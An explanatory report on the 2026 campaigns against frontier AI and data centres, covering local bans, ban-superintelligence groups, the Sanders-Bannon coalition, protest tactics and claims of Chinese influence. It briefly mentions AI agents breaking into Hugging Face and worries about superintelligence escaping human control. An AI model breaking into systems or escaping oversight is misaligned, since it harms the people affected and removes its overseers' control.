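When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby, 13% distrust of AI or the industry and 10% the cost of utilities, according to The Conversation. The low figure for utility costs is surprising, given how often campaigners talk about electricity bills. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, similarly found in April that many Americans cared more about how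 a data centre would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. But people answer open questions with what they think of first, so someone who wrote about water may still resent a higher bill.

Distrust of AI probably matters more than the 13% figure suggests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a November exit poll in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. People with no interest in chatbots have less reason to tolerate noise from a data centre's fans.

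### Water, electricity and jobs

Claims about water are weakest at the national level, where data centres use only a tiny share of American freshwater by Blaze Media's estimate. The local effect depends on the cooling system's design and the town's water supply. Grove City's measure applies to developments that use more than 500,000 gallons a day, about as much as 1,700 typical American homes. That could seriously strain a small town in a dry area but have little effect on a large city beside a lake. Brad Tietz, the industry's lobbyist in Ohio, argued in WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* that data centres use less water than many other industries. That may be true, but for neighbours the alternative to a data centre is often a field rather than another industry.

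The worry about electricity has a sounder basis. A site like Vineland's uses more electricity than two small cities, and utilities usually recover the cost of new power lines and plants from all their customers, so bills can rise for people who never use AI. Bills need not rise if the data centre pays for everything built to serve it, and they could fall if it also helps to pay for the existing grid. The effect depends heavily on the contract and on what regulators allow. One person in the Massachusetts survey said local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre arrived, but one person's account cannot show whether the data centre or something else, such as the price of gas, caused the increase.

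Companies can generate their own power instead of using the grid, which National Law Review suggests may help projects win approval. This may spare other customers the cost of new power lines, but it can put dozens of gas engines near homes and schools, as in Vineland.

The promise of permanent jobs is the industry's weakest argument. In Clarksville, supporters expect more than 200 permanent jobs from a $6.6 billion investment, or about $33 million per job. Construction provides far more work. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce says data centres supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, but that figure includes construction. The chamber helped fund the campaign against Trenton's ban.

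Tax revenue is a better argument, as long as the town collects it. The Ohio chamber says $96.50 of every $100 that data centres pay in property tax stays in the local community. That figure leaves out the tax they are excused from paying. Clarksville's deal, for example, cuts property tax by 65% for 30 years. In 2026, at least 25 states considered bills to cut such subsidies and eight passed them, according to CBPP, a think tank that studies state budgets. Only Maine ended its subsidies completely.

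### Whether fewer sites mean slower AI

A large enough shortage of sites would slow frontier AI companies down. Developers have cancelled more than $260 billion of planned data centres in 2026, according to figures from the news site Heatmap, cited by Mother Jones. The insurer Allianz estimates that another 47 gigawatts of planned projects are at risk from Democratic governors who support full or conditional moratoriums. That is about 25 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

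These numbers probably exaggerate the effect on AI. A developer may look at several sites for each one it builds on, and a cancelled project may reappear in the next county. Such estimates also tend to combine cancellations with delays. The research project Data Center Watch found opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, but more than half of the 17 projects were only delayed, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Its author acknowledged that opposition may have grown partly because companies were building much more.

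Relocation is already happening on a small scale. Applied Digital first wanted to build in Fargo, then switched to Harwood, just outside it. A limit of 25 megawatts could also spread the same computing power across more places. Matching Vineland's capacity would take 14 data centres of that size. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ban, suggested putting one small data centre in each of several Kansas towns. Splitting up the chips would make it harder to train a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would matter much less for answering chatbot queries.

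Local limits on data centres could also help the Big Tech companies that some populists want to weaken. According to National Law Review, existing data centres should become more valuable and charge higher rents as new ones become harder to build. Big Tech companies own most AI chips, so they could benefit at the expense of smaller rivals that rent them.

So far, local opposition will most likely raise costs and change where companies build data centres, delaying frontier models slightly at most. Statewide moratoriums could have a larger effect, particularly in Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants an immediate halt until the state has stricter rules. Her predecessor, Greg Abbott, also promised to stop issuing permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still granting some. Companies could also build abroad, though Trump has threatened to penalise those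 that do.

Local opposition is a limited tactic for people whose main concern is losing control of AI. A town in Ohio cannot arrange the international slowdown that Amodei and Hassabis want. A local ban on construction, like the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, leaves existing chips running, and a permit officer cannot tell whether a new building will be used to train a dangerous model or store medical records. Local opponents may also settle for concessions that do nothing for safety. Before the vote in Clarksville, the developer gave the school district $150,000 and opened an office in the town, which one leading opponent believed had helped to win people over.

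The argument for local campaigns is that they can win now, while no federal limit on frontier AI is close to passing. They also unite people who would not normally work together. Christopher is a Republican, and Kim Conard, who sued to get the Ottawa ban onto the ballot, is a Democrat. Both stayed with the campaign after the city ended its contract with the developer.

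## Campaigns to ban superintelligence and the coalition of left and right

A ban on superintelligence would need a national law or an international agreement, and until recently its advocates had few organised supporters. In June 2025 Waging Nonviolence (2025), a magazine about protest, reported "no mass mobilization" over AI, only isolated actions such as walkouts by Google staff over a Pentagon project and the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. By the end of 2026 several groups had paid staff, advertising budgets and allies in both parties.

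### The organisations and how they expect to win

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, published the 2023 pause letter. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, according to its own press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reports that Elon Musk and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn were early supporters. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI tokens then valued at about $665 million. FLI can therefore pay for large campaigns without raising money from many small donors.

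FLI recruits well-known people to sign public statements, then tries to reach voters who have never heard of those statements. In February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million (Combs 2026, *Protect what's human*). The first advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI also works on issues that have little to do with superintelligence. In March Ron DeSantis told Florida's state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Such projects give a Republican governor a reason to deal with an organisation that also wants to ban superintelligence, the industry's main goal.

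ControlAI puts most of its effort into persuading legislators directly, and some American evidence suggests this can work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Greg Casar became convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, about six representatives came through a meeting Soares had planned with one, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Legislators who are frightened in September may still vote against a ban the following spring, especially if few of their constituents have asked for one.

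PauseAI wants to supply those constituents. The Dutch engineer Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 by bringing together people online who wanted an international pause, and it grew to chapters in 15 countries, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. The parent group asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately secured by a binding treaty. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, explain the strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They expect a crisis to create a sudden chance for political change, and think a movement must already exist to use it. They also disclosed that PauseAI had only enough money to last until October 2026.

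PauseAI's chapters hold protests and meet politicians. They also look for allies among unions, parents and health workers by collecting stories about how AI has already changed people's lives. Fournes, who worked in the AI industry for 12 years, does not expect companies to respond to lobbying. Real Media reports that he encourages whistleblowers and tries to convince the public that working in AI is antisocial. That could push more employees to resign, like Coxon and Robert O'Callahan, who left a Google team designing faster AI chips. But several of the movement's most useful witnesses still work for AI companies, and they may be less willing to help people who treat their jobs as shameful.

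One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, warned that more skilled operators may take over a movement that builds up a great deal of political will without controlling how politicians use it. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in the nineteenth century to protect the public from railway companies and which the railways may have ended up using against their competitors. A new AI regulator could similarly protect today's leading laboratories from smaller rivals. Campaigners therefore have reason to be specific about the law they want, though this would make it harder to keep a broad coalition together.

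Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 as a grassroots group open to both parties. The group hopes to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

### Irreplaceable and the student walkouts

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Irreplaceable's recruitment page lists three goals for federal policy: protecting everyone's freedoms, ensuring everyone benefits economically from AI, and preventing superintelligence. Its organisers believe the government will respond only to coordinated public action.

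Students held a day of walkouts on 20 October. Irreplaceable had recruited organisers for more than 100 colleges and expected action in more than 50 places that day. The students demanded a pause on new AI development until the public had more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*.

Local organisers put their own concerns first. At Florida A&M, a historically Black university, students talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. At the Colorado School of Mines, Genevieve Morrison, an environmental engineering student, worried about the climate, cheating in class and jobs for programmers. The organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" for data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden,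 and Fort Collins*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union asked for "Schools, not screens", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports. In Washington, FOX 5 DC's headline, *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, suggested that the protest was about data centre construction. Students did not need a view on superintelligence to take part, which made the event easier to organise. It also means that a legislator could respond with a data centre bill and reasonably think it met the students' demands.

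Irreplaceable does not disclose its donors. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site hostile to effective altruism, found that the group was offering organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each, and quoted a sceptic who called it astroturfing. It also reported that Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable strategist, works for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that lent Humans First its starting money. According to the Washington Examiner, Ornstein helped organise Humans First's town hall in New York in March, before that group decided to work only with conservatives.

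Irreplaceable's hidden donors are a more serious problem than its paid organisers. The group criticises the financial influence of AI companies, but students cannot find out who is paying for the walkouts they join. Paying organisers does not make a campaign fake, since unions and parties pay theirs too.

### Three public statements

FLI organised the three best-known statements against the race to build more powerful AI. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* describes the first and third. The text of the third is on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

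| Statement | What signatories wanted | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk and more than 30,000 others |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson |
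| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles under five themes, including a conditional ban on superintelligence | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, PauseAI, ControlAI |

The pause letter made the idea famous but did not produce a pause. Musk, who had signed it, went on to found an AI company, xAI. The letter depended on the laboratories agreeing to stop, whereas the 2025 signatories called for a prohibition, which governments would have to enforce.

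The 2025 statement attracted people from well outside AI research, including five Nobel laureates, the actor Stephen Fry and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Its two conditions probably helped, because people who look forward to advanced AI can agree to wait for it, which is also why "pause until safe" does well in polls.

The 2026 declaration has five themes: people should stay in control of AI, power should not be concentrated in a few hands, human experience should be protected, individuals should keep their freedom to choose, and AI companies should be accountable for the harm they cause. FLI's release lists 33 principles, although an AFP report carried by TAG24 gives the number as 34. The more specific ones include denying AI systems legal personhood, requiring bots to be labelled, and making executives criminally liable when they are responsible for certain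 serious harms. Legislators could enact each of these without limiting how powerful the next AI models can be.

### How the coalition holds together

The declaration came out of a secret meeting. In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else FLI had invited, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reproduces the start of a report by The Verge. They included allies of Trump and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Joe Allen, whose ideas gave Humans First its name, was surprised by the range of views but said the participants quickly agreed on the main safety concerns.

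FLI deliberately kept the industry out, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises the same report. It had invited technology executives to its 2017 conference on AI principles at Asilomar, California, and its staff thought corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Excluding the companies made it easier for the participants to agree on an opponent, and it also meant that none of them would have to run a company under the rules they were proposing.

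The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) committed its signatories to little. In the PDF, they agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The introduction about a "race to replace" people appears under FLI's name, so a union could accept the principles without adopting FLI's account of what is wrong. The AFL-CIO's position is similarly limited, because its Tech Institute signed but the federation itself did not.

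Each organisation could then present the declaration to its own supporters in its own terms, so a conservative parent and a left-wing critic of the rich could sign the same text without reading each other's reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies presented it as an answer to a "transhumanist project" by Silicon Valley and the federal government to replace the human person and the family. Ekō, a progressive campaign group, attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and complains about energy and healthcare bills on its signature page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

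Hardin reports that 83% of Americans agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% with the second most popular, that companies should not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Both are easy to support, so it would be more useful to know which principle people would give up when two conflict, for example if keeping control required the government to monitor private computing closely.

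FLI has also helped to set up a more permanent body with a similar name, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. FLI's Anthony Aguirre founded it with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and three others. It plans to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The coalition may attract different supporters from PauseAI's, because people who want frontier development to stop may not want to help design better AI systems.

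### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, FLI brought many of these allies together in a Washington ballroom for what it called the Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people came, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Both Sanders and Bannon complained that a few rich people make decisions for everyone else. Sanders said the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution. Bannon, speaking directly after him, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

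Bannon said "We're not doomers", while Sanders talked about AI escaping human control. Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing, but Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that the speakers mostly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

Other speakers had more immediate goals. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, praised an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions to protect students' data and be open about how its technology works, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* before the event. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to pass a strong Kids Online Safety Act and refused to accept a bad AI law in exchange. Weingarten's approach depends on companies staying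 in business and keeping their promises, whereas Coxon, another speaker, had left Anthropic because he did not trust the industry to do its work safely.

Garcia's condition shows how Congress could split the coalition. If party leaders offered strict testing of frontier models in return for overriding state laws that protect children, some people whose main fear is extinction might accept, but parents like Garcia probably would not. The coalition has avoided such choices by not agreeing on a bill. Sanders and Casar used the Assembly to promote their ban, but speakers did not have to support it to share the stage.

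This makes the coalition easier to expand, but also easier to satisfy with a minor concession. On the day of the Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres. The speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. The day before the Assembly, Trump had called talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". A Republican could vote for lower electricity bills and tell voters that Congress had acted on AI, without restricting frontier development.

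### Churches and religious leaders

The Assembly's speakers included Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, issued in May 2026, carries more weight for Catholics than one archbishop's speech, because encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching.

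None of this commits all Catholics or evangelicals to a ban. Kim endorsed the declaration as an individual, so his endorsement does not bind the many denominations in his association. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed as organisations, but like the other signatories, they agreed only with the spirit of the principles.

Churches could still be very useful to the campaign. They already have meeting places, trusted leaders and members who vote for both parties, and PauseAI has to build all of these from nothing. A priest or pastor may also persuade people who would ignore a computer scientist from Berkeley.

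### Marches, hunger strikes and boycotts

PauseAI's protests are legal and usually polite. Its members demonstrated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That June they gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office for what was then PauseAI's largest protest, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. After a London march in February 2026, PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said that every protest had been bigger than the last, according to PauseAI (2026).

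Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, goes further and breaks the law nonviolently. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office, and police have arrested several of them. They hope arrests and trials will force the public to pay attention. The tactic needs very few people, but it can alienate those who agree with the protesters about AI and dislike disruption.

Some activists have used hunger strikes to pressure particular executives. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other developers did. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

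Trazzi made the same conditional request at the San Francisco march in March 2026, when protesters walked between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The demand is clever because a company loses nothing by agreeing unless its competitors also agree. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause on similar terms. But such promises are also easy to make if an executive expects at least one rival to refuse, so there would need to be a way to check which companies had stopped.

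Boycotts are less suited to stopping superintelligence. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, largely because Greg Brockman had given money to a pro-Trump super PAC and immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google still funds the same research. A boycott might change OpenAI's political donations, but it could slow frontier development only if customers left all the leading companies at once.

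### Violence and the radical flank

In April 2026 attackers targeted Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, in one case with a petrol bomb. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the violence, but the attacks still damaged them because critics could argue that anyone who believes a few executives are about to kill humanity might feel entitled to stop them by force. Campaigners cannot fully answer this argument by softening their language, since many believe that extinction is possible. They can make clear that they want laws and treaties, and they can exclude people who advocate violence.

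Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's extreme members can increase or reduce support for its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. More radical demands did not have this effect without radical tactics.

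Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence from real protests. They surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This suggests that Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI or FLI even if most people dislike the blockades.

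Violence has a worse record outside experiments. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that peaceful ones increased support for Democrats among white voters nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. He estimated that the violent protests probably helped Richard Nixon win the presidency in 1968. None of these studies was about AI, and the experiments measured attitudes towards organisations, not changes in the law. They support peaceful disruption by a group the public can easily tell apart from the moderates. They give very little reason to think attacks on executives would help, particularly since most people know too little about the AI movement to distinguish its factions.

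### The nuclear freeze as a model

In the first week of December 2026, Irreplaceable began a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is modelled on the 1980s campaign to freeze the US and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's executive director, argues that a pause would give Congress, which works slowly, enough time to write good laws.

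The nuclear freeze campaign began with a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student. She wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people avoided campaigns against individual weapons because those campaigns involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. In 1980 the peace activist Randy Kehler and others got the proposal onto the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. Ronald Reagan carried the districts, and 59% of voters there supported the proposal. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate. In 1982 around a million people marched in New York, and the following year the House passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

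This history comes from The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from a book that argues for stopping the AI industry. The extract draws on the historian Henry Maar, who concluded that religious groups were the freeze's most significant supporters and called the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". For AI campaigners to get similar help, a national bishops' conference would have to adopt their demand, a much bigger step than an archbishop speaking at an event.

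The early freeze votes were all about the same national demand, so each local victory added to the support for it. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 look similar, but Congress cannot tell from a ban on data centres in Trenton, Ohio, whether people there want OpenAI to stop training models.

Forsberg's proposal also bound both sides. Aroneanu's argument about giving Congress time would apply even to a pause in the United States alone, but opponents would say that China could use such a pause to catch up. An international pause would address that objection but would be harder to achieve. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that only a worldwide prohibition would work, because no foreseeable technical method would keep humans in control of systems much smarter than they are.

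Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk through their company Gladstone AI, think a treaty is very unlikely. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they pointed out that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. They expect Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate directly, but only after an AI incident that kills many people. A treaty could still be necessary, but their objections suggest that campaigners should put money into ways of verifying a pause as well as into protests.

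The public was also much more concerned about nuclear war during the freeze campaign than it is about AI now. In December 1983, 24% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July. Days before the survey, an estimated 100 million people had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. In September 2026, fewer than 1% of voters named AI or data centres as their top issue. The Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that month as in the whole previous year, yet it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The freeze shows that concern can grow very quickly after a vivid event, but the Hugging Face break-in did not have an effect on that scale.

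The nuclear campaign also lost much of its cross-party support. Every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed a freeze, and the nominee, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Reagan. Kehler later regretted working with politicians who had joined mainly because they disliked Reagan. Irreplaceable could repeat this mistake, since many of its staff come from progressive climate groups and its clearest allies in Congress are on the left. Aroneanu expects more Republicans to change their minds, but that will be harder if a freeze becomes a Democratic slogan.

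The movement never won a freeze, but Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began negotiations that led to much deeper cuts, and the two countries' arsenals eventually shrank by more than 80%. Maar gives public pressure part of the credit. It is unclear how much that pressure mattered, because Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, after the movement's peak, and had his own reasons to want an agreement. The delay also matters more for AI, because governments could dismantle nuclear warheads years after building them, but a treaty would come too late if a superintelligent system had already escaped human control.

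## National identity and sovereignty as arguments

Both opponents of frontier AI and governments that want to build more of it appeal to national identity and sovereignty. Sovereignty arguments present AI as a threat or a help to a nation's power to decide its own affairs, and the people who make them may want to stop the technology, control it or own it. Bernie Sanders has called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and ControlAI's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat the British state. Donald Trump invokes America to argue for faster construction, and British ministers defend data centres as a matter of sovereignty.

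Four different arguments share this vocabulary.

| Argument | Some who make it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The nation must win the AI race | Trump, Senator John Fetterman | Building |
| The nation must cut off its rivals | Steve Bannon, many Republicans in Congress | Building or restraint |
| The nation must not depend on foreign AI | British ministers, the European Commission | Usually building at home, sometimes limits on foreign companies |
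| The people, not companies or machines, must rule | Sanders, Bannon, ControlAI | Restraint |

A government can cut off a rival to protect its lead while building as fast as possible, or to make slowing down less risky, so the policy can serve either side. Some of the arguments also merge. The title of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), for example, combines fear of a rival with fear of dependence.

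### Beating China and putting America first

Trump argues that AI will bring wealth and military power to whichever country leads in it. In July 2025 he declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. His administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and "reap the broad economic and military benefits". He has also applied the argument to towns, warning that those opposed to data centres could become "backwards and poor".

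Some Democrats agree with him about China. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction "idiocy" because it would give China an advantage, and Fetterman, from Pennsylvania, called it "China First". Warner was taking a political risk, because support for new data centres in Virginia had fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026).

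Bannon also regards China as an enemy, but he thinks Americans need protection from their own technology companies too. Humans First, whose May letter he signed, complains that an unelected elite builds AI with American data, energy and infrastructure and decades of publicly funded research, then expects the public to put up with the results. On this view, the public has already contributed to AI and should have a say in it. Trump and Bannon both claim to put America first, but Trump is thinking of a country competing with other countries, and he wants fewer rules. Bannon is thinking mostly of citizens competing with a few rich men for control of their own government, and he wants the state to approve models before release.

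The disagreement depends partly on what winning would mean. If AI remains a tool that its owners control, a slower country could lose markets and military strength, and Trump's argument is strong. But a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were no safer for Americans because they belonged to an American company. Trump has responded to this danger with voluntary measures. Frank Hansen reports in the British left-wing magazine *Chartist* that Trump announced a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" under which the leading American companies police themselves.

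Bannon also has to address the risk that strict AI rules in the United States could let China catch up. His solution is to stop American technology from reaching China.

### A treaty with China or a quarantine

Sanders and Bannon proposed different approaches to China at the Pro-Human Assembly in September. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" its whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic regulation. Curi quotes him listing what China should no longer get, including chips, black-market chips and stolen technology.

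The United States can start a quarantine without China's agreement. But a quarantine would only delay China, and a superintelligent system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be just as dangerous to Americans. A treaty could deal with that danger if China agreed to one and inspectors could check that both countries had stopped.

Sanders and Bannon both support export controls, and are closer on the issue than they sound in their speeches. Both of Sanders's bills rely on these controls, but under his data centre bill China could regain access to chips by passing laws like those he wants in the United States. Bannon wants to keep the Chinese Communist Party away from American AI altogether, which would leave Washington with less to offer in a negotiation.

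China's official position does not fit either plan. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI must always remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, an obvious reference to American export controls. At the same time, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, call for faster innovation and a nationwide "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy. Neither document commits China to stopping short of superintelligence.

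Sanders has tried to show that Chinese experts share his worries. In April 2026 he held a panel in the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers came from Beijing: Zeng Yi, who runs an institute for AI safety and governance, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who also advises China's cabinet. Xue called the idea of an AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate. His remarks lend some support to talks but are far from an endorsement of a pause.

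Xue has also argued that American chip restrictions backfire by pushing Chinese companies to innovate. He may be right, but he advises the Chinese government and would have reason to say this even if the restrictions worked.

Some conservatives object that a treaty would itself take away Americans' sovereignty. In *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, Greenfield (2026) attacks the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group based in Rome that PauseAI US has joined. The coalition wants a global federal organisation with exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research. Greenfield suspects that AI is a pretext for global government, as he thinks climate change was. The coalition gives him some grounds, since it says its proposed assembly could later extend to climate and the "digital public sphere".

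A treaty would not require a world government. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspections of each other's missile sites without creating one. Inspectors in American data centres would still be a real intrusion, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely superintelligence is to take power away from governments altogether.

### The charge that China is behind the opposition

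The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, described Sanders's panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign against American AI. It claimed that the campaign consisted of state media, American non-profits funded by a businessman in Shanghai, and donations from foreign billionaires. Republicans in Congress have repeated much of this argument, mostly about data centres.

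OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably employed by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They asked for comments and comic strips about a grid operator's auctions, which help set electricity prices, and blamed data centres for higher household bills. Accounts on X then posted the results with links to genuine news stories.

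OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified got little or no engagement, and put the operation in the lowest category on a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. Its finding that the campaign failed is especially credible because OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought opponents of data centres were Chinese dupes. X found more accounts in August. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reported that about 200 of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts had posted about data centres. That is 0.1% of the network, which suggests that the subject was not a high priority for whoever ran it.

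State media have been more open. Roth (2026), in *Whose AI?*, reports that Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, counted around 700 mentions of data centres by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026. That is not many for the media of three countries, and much of the content came from American journalists. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found accounts that reposted images first shown by the American broadcaster PBS, as well as Chinese articles that repeated reporting by Reuters and *The New York Times*. Alethea told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact and that it would be dishonest to suggest otherwise.

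The institute sees hypocrisy in this coverage because China pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. That suggests Beijing would welcome a slowdown in American construction, but it doesn't show that Beijing's broadcasts have caused one.

The evidence about money deserves more attention than the evidence about bots, because an organiser can achieve more at a council meeting than a bot can online. Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold his software company and lives in Shanghai, channelled about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that groups he funded closely follow Chinese government positions. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes a letter from two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asking the Treasury and the tax authority to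 investigate. They cited a Bitcoin Policy Institute finding that the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which shares some leaders with one Singham-funded news outlet, had taken part in 21 local campaigns. These campaigns contributed to 10 moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects.

Even if the party were responsible for all 11 moratoriums and bans, it would account for about 2% of the more than 530 counties and towns that had restricted data centres by August. Most of the $278 million dates from before data centres became a major dispute, so the total does not measure spending against them.

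The other donors the institute names are not Chinese. They include Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and the Oak Foundation, set up by a British billionaire. The institute links Oak to Beijing mostly through grants meant to reduce environmental damage from China's infrastructure projects abroad. The institute also finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced his data centre bill 107 days after more than 230 organisations had asked Congress for a moratorium. But groups write such letters to get bills introduced, and three and a half months is not remarkably fast.

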